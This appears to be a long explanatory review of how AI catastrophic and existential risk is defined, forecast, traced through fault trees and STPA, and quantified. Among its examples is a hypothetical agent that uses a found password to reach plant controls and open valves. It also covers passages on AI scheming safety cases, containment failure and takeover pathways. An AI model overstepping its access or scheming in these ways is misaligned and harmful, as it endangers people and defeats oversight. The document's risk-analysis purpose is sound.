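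The entry also has to specify who must survive. Greaves's best definition of an extinction catastrophe is the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, as under Bostrom's, the replacement of people by flourishing machines might not count. Greaves reads Ord's "humanity" similarly broadly. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to bring it about. Under the wide definition, a developer who expected such AIs to replace humans could honestly report a low existential risk. The entry would be harder to misread if it defined extinction as "no living humans remain".

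### The dispute over the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

Nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI, so forecasters can't estimate its probability by counting similar events, as a car insurer does. They also can't calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how often a huge one should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record on other questions.

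Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good forecasting record isn't enough to trust someone's estimates of tiny risks. One forecaster always gives an event's true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

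Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials know what to do with estimates of the chance of doom. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put that chance at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that description for a figure about a thousand times lower.

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an event with no precedent. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't make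 the risk smaller.

A product manager at Metaculus wrote another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which defends probabilities as a way to hold forecasters to account and as a complement to scenario planning. This defense works best for AI milestones that arrive within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of those. It works less well for extinction, since nobody would survive to score the forecast.

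Their argument is a good reason not to treat "3%" as a measurement, but a weaker reason to drop the extinction entry, because an assessor can describe how extinction might happen, give a wide range, or write "no defensible estimate".

### Damage that builds up slowly

Many people picture an existential catastrophe as a sudden event. Ord wrote of "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis. The usual version of the hypothesis is that an extremely capable AI system escapes human control and abruptly kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects.

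Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms from AI build up over years and weaken the systems that would normally absorb a shock. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. For example, false news could erode trust in officials while automated trading makes markets more fragile and frequent cyberattacks wear down power companies. A blackout might then set off a bank run that the government can't stop because people no longer believe its announcements.

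The usual labels make this hard to see. Researchers tend to file false news and cyberattacks under "social" or "ethical" risks and leave "existential" for superintelligence. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru differed from his own and were not as "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some of the harms that concern Gebru are early steps toward the outcome Hinton fears. Legal definitions can also leave out accumulated harm, since California's act counts harm from "a single incident".

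Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is an argument about what could happen, without an estimate of how likely it is. The paper doesn't establish how much damage a society can take before it becomes fragile, so an assessor would struggle to tell when that point was near. Societies also repair themselves, so several bad trends don't have to lead to collapse.

Some slow pathways may not end in a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people handing over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take those decisions back, perhaps while remaining alive and prosperous. There might be no day when anyone could say the catastrophe had happened.

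### What the forecasts refer to

Public estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty, but they don't all describe the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | By when | Probability |
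|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
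| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given | 25% |

The first two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Superforecasters are people with strong records on other questions, mostly about politics and economics. The figures are medians, and the AI experts disagreed widely: a quarter gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a follow-up with 22 participants, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a "skeptical" group put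 it at 0.12%.

The tournament's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert survey, which also asked about different rates of progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance of the catastrophe by 2050 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 5% chance if AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from different expectations about capabilities.

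The automated forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which puts the same questions to four leading AI models and takes the median answer. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July 2026, which is a reason to take the answers seriously. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to AI models, because a good score on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at estimating very rare events.

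Amodei's 25% is the hardest figure to interpret. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he gave it when an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", a term he said he hated. Axios defines the term as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei said only that things would go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute describes the 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is more specific than what he said. Some of the gap between his 25% and the experts' 2% may come from this difference in wording.

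Different wording can't explain the gap between the experts' estimate and Hubinger's, which Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. The experts gave a 2% chance to a broader outcome than extinction, over a period more than twice as long as Hubinger's. Asking both about the same outcome over the same period would widen the gap, so Hubinger and the median expert do disagree about AI.

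A survey question can also combine different outcomes. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Two researchers could both answer 10% when one is thinking of everyone dying and the other of everyone living under the control of machines.

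None of the rows about mass death would capture slow damage well. If AI caused an extra 1% of people to die each year for 30 years, the total could pass 2 billion, yet AI would never have killed 10% of people within any five-year period.

### When the category changes a decision

Sienicki and Sienicki split the risk of reaching an existential outcome through a catastrophe into two factors:

P(existential outcome through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe)

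"No recovery" here means extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The equation follows from the basic rules of probability, and the two factors don't have to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. Assume that humanity then either recovers or goes extinct, with a 5% chance of extinction. The overall chance of extinction is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A government can afford only one of two measures. Measure A halves the chance of the catastrophe, perhaps through tighter control of dangerous laboratory supplies. Measure B cuts the chance of extinction after a catastrophe from 5% to 1%, perhaps through food reserves and remote shelters.

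| | Catastrophe | Extinction, given a catastrophe | Extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 23.2 million |
| Measure A | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 11.6 million |
| Measure B | 2% | 1% | 0.02% | 17.4 million |

Measure A prevents more catastrophes and saves more of the people now alive, but Measure B prevents more extinctions, so the government can't choose until it decides how much worse extinction is than the 8 billion deaths it involves. With these numbers, B is the better choice if extinction is worse than about 27 billion deaths, or three to four times the present population. Parfit would have considered it far worse than that, while someone who counts only living people would choose A.

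Measure A may also change which catastrophes remain, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn. If it prevented only those that humanity would have recovered from, the remaining 1% chance of catastrophe would still include the full 0.1% chance of extinction. The second factor, the probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction, would rise from 5% to 10%, and A would not reduce the risk of extinction. The government should therefore compare the final probabilities of extinction rather than either factor alone.

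The equation leaves out permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for these losses, including the gradual loss of human control, which shelters and food reserves would do nothing to address.

In other cases the category makes no difference. Suppose a developer's new model has a 10% chance of killing a million people within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action to reduce it. The developer would have to act whether the chance of extinction was 1%, one in a million or unknown.

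People who disagree about extinction may still agree about smaller harms. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A government could plan hospital capacity or emergency power using either figure without settling the odds of extinction.

### Recording whether people could recover

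An assessor can record how reversible the harm from each pathway is, instead of sorting risks into "existential" and "other". The entry would describe what people would lose, what they would need to restore it, and how long that might take. The examples below are invented, except for the chemical release and Greaves's dictatorship, which appeared earlier.

| Pathway | What people lose | What recovery needs | Reversibility |
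|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent opens the valves at a chemical plant | 60 lives and the plant | Money and builders | The plant reopens in three years; the deaths are permanent |
| Hospitals come to depend on an AI system | The ability to treat patients without it | Trained staff and separate equipment | Two years if they start now, and longer each year they wait |
| A dictatorship uses AI to control the world | Free elections and independent courts | A successful revolt | About a 1% chance |
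| AI causes human extinction | Everyone | Nothing would be enough | None |

Readers who care most about permanent losses can start with the last two rows. The hospital row would probably never count as "existential", but it shows the kind of slow damage that worries Kasirzadeh. The hospitals might keep the legal right to switch the system off long after they had lost the staff to manage without it. An assessor who updated the row each year would see the recovery time growing early enough for the hospitals to train people.

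Permanence is hard to prove, so the entry should include a date where possible. People can eventually check a claim like "no free election within 50 years", but not "democracy never returns". Sienicki and Sienicki similarly advise assessors to describe a failure to recover by a given date in those terms, and to call a loss irreversible only if they can explain what would block every realistic way back. Where nobody can estimate the chance of recovery, the assessor can write "unknown" and list what would have to survive for recovery to be possible.

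## Tracing the steps from an AI system to a harm

The one-line entry for the chemical plant release in the table above doesn't show whether the release could happen or what would stop it. To find out, an assessor has to write out the steps between the AI agent and the open valves, which is called pathway-based assessment.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization SaferAI, define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building means laying out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation means judging how likely and how damaging each path is. They want both because people who estimate without a scenario tend to measure whatever is easiest to measure, and scenarios alone aren't enough to compare options.

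Writing down the steps is useful even before anyone estimates anything. Building the model exposes hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps where an attack is most likely to stall, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

### Writing a pathway

Touzet and colleagues list what a complete scenario has to name: the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm. In practice an assessor can work as follows:

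1. List the hazards, including what the system can do and what it has access to.
2. Name the triggering event that starts the accident or attack.
3. Write each step from that event to the harm, in order.
4. Mark the safeguards that already exist at each step.
5. Record how severe the harm is and whether people could recover from it.

Suppose a maintenance contractor for the chemical plant runs an AI agent overnight to repair its clients' software. The hazard is the agent's skill at getting past obstacles, combined with its access to the plant's office network. The trigger comes when a repair requires access the agent doesn't have, and the agent tries a password it found in an old file.

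| Step | Existing safeguard | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the network that controls the valves | Separate networks for office work and valves | Whether any cable or account connects them |
| It sends a command that opens the valves | An operator has to approve the command | Whether anyone is on duty at night |
| The valves stay open | An automatic shutoff | When engineers last tested it |
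| Gas reaches people nearby | Alarms and an evacuation plan | How long the last drill took |

At the end of the pathway the assessor enters the deaths, the damage and the time to recover.

A list of hazards depends heavily on what the people making it happen to remember. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading developers' safety policies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

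*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for tracing these steps. It takes probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and changes how assessors search for hazards. An assessor goes through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and surroundings it can act through, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor imagines it at the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and asks what new harm becomes possible. For example, the contractor's agent might be harmless at its current skill level until someone gives it access to a second network.

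The assessor also looks separately for harm from competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wants, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people do want. An agent that gets around a lock shows competence, and one that mistakes the real valves for a practice copy shows incompetence. Wisakanto and colleagues think standard tests of accuracy and robustness mostly catch incompetence, but they expect the larger harms to come from competence, which is harder to test for.

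They trace pathways both forwards from the AI system and backwards from the harm. Someone who works backwards from a poisoned town may think of a broken shutoff that someone studying only the AI could easily miss. Their method covers many pathways in little depth, which they defend by arguing that a mediocre answer to the right question is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

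### Four kinds of diagram

A fault tree starts with one harm and works back to its causes. The plant's tree might look like this:

- **Gas from the plant kills people** if all of these happen:
  - The valves open at the wrong time, for any one of these reasons:
    - The agent opens them on its own, which requires both that
      - it gets into the control network, and
      - the control system accepts its command without an operator's approval.
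    - An attacker uses the agent to open them.
    - Something else opens them.
  - The automatic shutoff fails, for either of these reasons:
    - Someone has taken it out of service.
    - Something else stops it working.
  - People don't get away in time.

Engineers write "all of these" as an AND gate and "any one of these" as an OR gate. They then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. This tree has six, because the valves can open in three ways and the shutoff can fail in two. All six include a late evacuation, so a faster alarm would help however the release began.

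Fault trees work less well for analyzing the inside of an AI model. Wisakanto and colleagues note that engineers can analyze a power grid part by part, using the failure rate of each transformer and breaker, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also cause harm through a series of steps that nobody included in the tree. The researchers compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. The tree above avoids part of this problem by treating the agent as a single component and analyzing the plant around it.

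An event tree runs forwards from a starting event. Suppose the agent is already in the control network. The first branch is whether security software cuts it off. If it doesn't, the next is whether the shutoff closes the valves, and if that fails, the last is whether people get away. The event tree shows all four possible endings, which are a blocked intrusion, a lost day of production, a ruined plant with nobody hurt, and 60 deaths, whereas a fault tree would show only the deaths.

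A bow-tie diagram puts one event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences and the barriers that limit them on the right. In Touzet and colleagues' example, the event is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left include tests designed to provoke bad behavior and limits on computing power. Those on the right include an international shutdown protocol and an incident plan prepared in advance. A company that draws its own bow-tie can quickly see if it has many barriers against the causes but none to limit the consequences.

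The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen without any part breaking. As Mylius describes it, the analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For every instruction in the diagram, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these might happen. At the plant, an operator might order a shutdown too late because the screen showed the agent's report that all was well instead of the valve positions.

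*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. Even if an audit of the warning system alone found it accurate and fair, a baby could still die because a doctor misread the warning. If the hospital required doctors to follow the warnings, the software would in effect be controlling the doctor. The paper's lists of losses also include patient privacy and, for the image generators, creativity and diversity, which don't easily fit an engineer's usual idea of an accident.

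| Diagram | Question it helps with | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | What would have to go wrong for this harm to happen? | Accidents with known parts; misuse that needs several separate ingredients |
| Event tree | Once this has started, how could it end? | Accidents and attacks with a clear beginning |
| Bow-tie | Which safeguards come before and after this event? | Accidents and misuse where several organizations share the work |
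| STPA | Which decisions could be unsafe even if every part works? | Accidents involving people and software; some slow social harm |

The last column is only a rule of thumb. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which diagram suits which class of AI risk.

Misuse is awkward for all four because attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first 100 fraudulent emails fail will write the 101st differently, so an assessor who treats every attempt as independent, with the same odds of success, will underestimate the chance that one eventually works. Defenders adapt too, so a diagram of an attack goes out of date and somebody has to keep redrawing it.

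### Published maps of AI risk

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, an early attempt to map AI risk this way. The harm at the top of the tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people in every respect) that has improved itself and taken control.

The tree has six conditions that must all hold. It must be possible for an AI to improve itself to that level, someone must build an AI that starts the process, and efforts to contain it must fail. Human attempts to give it safe goals must also fail, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and it must be impossible to deter. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, but a reader who thinks any condition is impossible can reject the whole pathway and say why. They added "other" branches for causes they hadn't thought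 of. They drew a gate marked "AND/OR?" where it was unclear whether one failure would be enough or several would have to coincide.

The tree covers one type of disaster, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six and breaks each into a hazard, an event and a consequence. Biological weapons fit this pattern well: a model has dangerous biological skills, someone releases a pathogen, and people die. Chin found no single triggering event for environmental damage, because emissions from data centers build up continuously. For a war that grows out of a race to develop AI, Chin writes under "event" that almost anything could trigger it.

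Sudden loss of control to a superintelligence is hard to trace for a different reason. Chin notes that arguments for this risk usually present catastrophe as the default outcome and don't spell out the physical steps. To draw a pathway, Chin borrowed one from a work of fiction in which an AI makes biological weapons and drones. People who take the risk seriously can reply that a superintelligence would find a route nobody has imagined. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar point about fault trees. The reply may be right, but it leaves an assessor with no later steps to check. Chin therefore puts most of the safeguards at the start of the pathway, such as halting development before an AI can do dangerous amounts of AI research by itself.

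### Harm without hidden aims

A 2026 review shows what re-examining the pathways to harm can add. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It said that to do this, a model would need to understand its own situation and be very good at acting unnoticed, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have these abilities.

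In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did their own pathway analysis, brainstorming as a group and then working out four pathways in detail. In some, a model causes severe harm directly, while in others it first weakens the company's safeguards and a later model does the damage. A model could weaken safeguards without bad intent, because staff could come to rely on it so much that their own checks get worse. The reviewers concluded that "mundane unreliability" could also cause severe harm.

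A model can cause harm by mistake without hiding anything, so a stealth test would not reveal this danger. DeepMind's argument was about misaligned AI and perhaps was never meant to cover ordinary errors, but a manager deciding whether to use the model needs to know about both dangers. The reviewers showed that these pathways are conceivable but not how likely they are.

### Where the argument over labels comes back

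Barrett and Baum wrote that they were "intentionally mute" on what counts as a major global catastrophe, because the answer would not affect their model. They could leave the definition open because the conditions in their tree are factual claims. Someone who worries only about extinction and someone who would call 60 deaths a catastrophe can both ask whether containment would fail, just as both can look up when engineers last tested the plant's shutoff.

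They did make one exception, assuming that a superintelligence able to dominate humanity would not in itself be a catastrophe. For someone who thinks it would be, because people would no longer control their own future, the first three of the six conditions are enough, whatever the AI's goals. A disagreement about values therefore changes the tree by changing the event at the top. An assessor can avoid choosing by entering "people lose control" and "many people die" as separate harms, with the first as a step towards the second.

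DeepMind's safety case didn't define "severe harm", and DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts. The reviewers, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, thought the developer should still say what scale of harm its argument covered, so they defined severe harm as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The plant release would qualify because of its financial losses, but not its number of deaths. The reviewers needed a threshold because they were testing a claim that severe harm could not happen, but they could have traced the same pathways without one.

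Labels also influence which pathways people trace. A team that sets out to find "existential" risks will probably leave out pathways such as hospital staff forgetting how to work without AI. Rismani and colleagues see this as a reason to list losses at the start, so that others can see what is missing and object. A practical rule would be to let every party add pathways before anyone removes one.

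People can also disagree about where a pathway ends. After the release, the government might close similar plants, which might lead to shortages of chemicals for treating water. Chin calls such later harms second-order effects and gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political breakdown. Someone who fears the collapse of civilization will want to keep tracing these effects, while a skeptic may want to stop at the plant's boundary. Each further step needs its own evidence, so it is reasonable to stop when nobody can say what evidence would count for or against the next step. The assessor should mark where they stopped so that a critic who has such evidence can continue.

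Tracing backwards has the same problem, and the choice of starting point affects who gets the blame. A pathway that starts with the contractor's decision to run the agent overnight makes the contractor look responsible. If it starts earlier, with a developer that rushed out the agent to beat a competitor, the developer looks responsible too.

### How a pathway map can mislead

Any map of the pathways from an AI system to harm leaves some out. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, and that there is no objective criterion for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, where specialists have catalogued attack methods for years. Warning signs include a map whose pathways all depend on the same ability or come from the same well-known report, and one whose line for "other" is empty.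 An incomplete map can still help people compare two safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe.

A vivid story can mislead in the other direction, by making a harm seem more likely than it is. Touzet and colleagues warn that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily call an example to mind. Detail also makes a story more convincing, even though adding detail can never make it more likely. For example, an agent is less likely to get in on a Sunday night with a password from an old file than to get in at any time by any means. When a step has more detail than evidence, an assessor can remove the detail and ask people to judge again. If they now think the harm is less likely, the detail had raised their first estimate.

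Shared causes are easy to miss because diagrams put related failures in separate boxes. In the plant's fault tree, the valves and the shutoff are on different branches. If both take commands from the same network, one intrusion could defeat both. An assessor who multiplied two 1 in 100 chances of failure would get 1 in 10,000, when the real figure might be close to 1 in 100. AI abilities can be linked too. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. But the number of pairs to check grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten, so most current risk models assume that the factors are independent. Assessors should doubt that two safeguards are independent whenever they share a network, a supplier, a team or an AI model.

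Slow harm of the kind Kasirzadeh describes may never appear on the map because it has no triggering event. Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control lists AI displacing human labor as the event, which could take decades. In the hospital example, each yearly review might show only a small change since the last one, and that is itself a warning sign. Comparing every year with the same starting year would show the total decline. The assessor can also use a threshold in place of the missing event, such as fewer than half the nurses on a ward being able to work without the system. STPA may help because an analyst who draws the feedback in a hospital might notice that managers receive no reports on fading skills.

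### Time, expertise and whether two teams would agree

Pathway-based assessment takes weeks or months of skilled work. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In the insulin pump study by Rismani and colleagues, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The analysis of image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Six people spent about four person-months on the DeepMind review, though that included much more than the pathways.

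Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop feared that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks. Reusing work would help, since much of the plant's map concerns networks, valves and alarms, which stay the same when the contractor installs a new model. In cybersecurity, assessors can also build on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation or loss of control. A large, detailed diagram built on thin evidence can give a false sense of accuracy.

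Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether two teams would draw the same map of one AI system. Rismani and colleagues expect differences because analysts' values and assumptions affect what they include. They recommend that several analysts work separately and then compare their lists. The DeepMind case also suggests that maps would differ, since outsiders found routes to severe harm that the developer hadn't accounted for in its argument.

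Such a comparison could also give a rough estimate of how many pathways both teams missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 pathways, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways, so its 15 may be about half of all pathways, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they missed about five. The true total is probably higher, because both teams would remember the same famous scenarios.

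Two teams can map the steps to a harm differently and still give the same advice. Jackson and colleagues point out that models with very different damage estimates may produce the same ranking of safeguards. One team at the plant might worry about attackers and the other about an unreliable agent, and both could recommend a shutoff that works without the network.

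## Estimating how likely and how harmful a pathway is

Two teams can agree that a chemical plant needs a better shutoff without making any numerical estimates. But if the owner can afford the shutoff or a faster alarm but not both, someone has to judge how much harm each would prevent. Numbers also help an assessor separate the risk that an AI model adds from the risk that already existed.

### From a pathway to a number

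The basic calculation multiplies how often someone starts down a pathway, how likely they are to complete it, and how much harm follows. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds SaferAI's method around this calculation.

Suppose criminals try 20 times a year to extort money from a certain kind of large company. About 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500 million in damage. The expected damage is 20 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $100 million a year. Then an AI model comes out that makes attacks quicker to prepare and more likely to work. The criminals now try 30 times a year, and 1.5% of attempts succeed.

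| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 20 | 1% | $100 million |
| More attempts only | 30 | 1% | $150 million |
| Better odds only | 20 | 1.5% | $150 million |
| Both | 30 | 1.5% | $225 million |

The marginal risk is $125 million a year. More attempts alone would add $50 million, better odds alone would also add $50 million, and the other $25 million arises only when both occur together. A defender who cancelled out either effect would therefore prevent $75 million of damage a year, more than half of what the AI model added.

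The result depends on the baseline, which people often don't know. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, reviews 27 estimates from a literature whose figures range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised cybercrime damage by 20%, it would add about $100 billion a year, or between $20 billion and $200 billion across that interval.

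### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

Every input in the example is a guess, so the result should be a range. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in each of three ranges: 10 to 90 attempts a year, a success rate of 0.5% to 4.5%, and average damage of $167 million to $1.5 billion. Each range runs from a third of the best guess to three times it.

Multiplying the three lowest values gives about $8 million a year, and multiplying the three highest gives about $6 billion. But the three guesses are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from each range, favoring those near the best guess, and multiplies them. It repeats this thousands of times and shows how often each result comes up. If the errors are unrelated, and each guess is as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor, about 90% of the results fall between $34 million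 and $1.5 billion.

The average of those results is about $440 million, nearly twice the $225 million from multiplying the best guesses. The high results are much further above $225 million than the low ones are below it, so they pull the average up. An assessor should therefore say whether a headline figure is the average or the middle result.

The damage per attack also varies. If nine in ten successful attacks cost $100 million each and the tenth costs $4.1 billion, the average is still $500 million. An insurer would want to know about the tenth attack, since rare large losses can make up most of the total.

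### When steps succeed together

An attack's chance of success usually depends on several steps, and combining their probabilities incorrectly can cause the largest errors in an estimate. Suppose an attack has four steps and each succeeds 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.81% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all need the same skill, it succeeds 30% of the time, about 37 times as often.

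Most real attacks probably fall somewhere in between, and Jackson and colleagues call the usual assumption of independence "rarely justified".

An assessor can avoid the assumption by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. If the first step has a 30% chance, and each of the three later steps has an 80% chance once the attacker reaches it, the attack succeeds about 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This works only if the experts notice the condition. If they give each step's general success rate instead, the assessor will get 0.81% again.

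A Bayesian network represents such links as a diagram of boxes and arrows, in which the probabilities in each box depend on the boxes that point to it. When someone learns something about one box, a computer recalculates the probabilities in the others.

For example, an assessor might think there is a 25% chance that the new AI model greatly helps attackers, raising their success rate to 3%, and a 75% chance that it leaves the rate at 1%. That averages out at the 1.5% used above. Researchers then run an experiment that would come out positive 80% of the time if the model greatly helps and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After a positive result, the chance that the model greatly helps is

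(0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 57%

The expected success rate rises to about 2.1%. With 30 attempts a year, the expected damage rises from $225 million to about $321 million.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to combine different kinds of evidence about AI and cyberattacks. Large networks are hard to fill in. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they are poorly suited to cases where attacks prompt better defenses, which then change the attacks.

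### Asking experts in a structured way

Where nobody has counted the attempts or the successes, assessors have to ask people for estimates. Structured elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining those estimates. The Delphi method, used in the 2026 survey of AI risks, is one version, and SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate").

Each expert gives four numbers for every question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They also write down their reasons, then meet to discuss their differences and answer again separately. The range and confidence level show how uncertain each expert is, because an expert who says only "30%" might mean "about 28% to 32%" or might have very little idea.

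Making these estimates takes time and money. SaferAI spent eight weeks and $10,000 assessing a single type of attack, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, its summary of the work. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a much larger effort in which several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of values for five American nuclear plants. AI developers release new models too often for assessments to take that long.

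### SaferAI's nine models of cybercrime

The most detailed public attempt to combine these methods for AI is SaferAI's study of cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, covering attacks that range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to the most capable governments spying on each other. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.

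The results are in dollars per year, so nobody had to decide whether any of these attacks was "catastrophic". For simplicity, the team counted only economic damage, although it acknowledged that cyberattacks can kill people. An assessor of the chemical release would need to count deaths separately.

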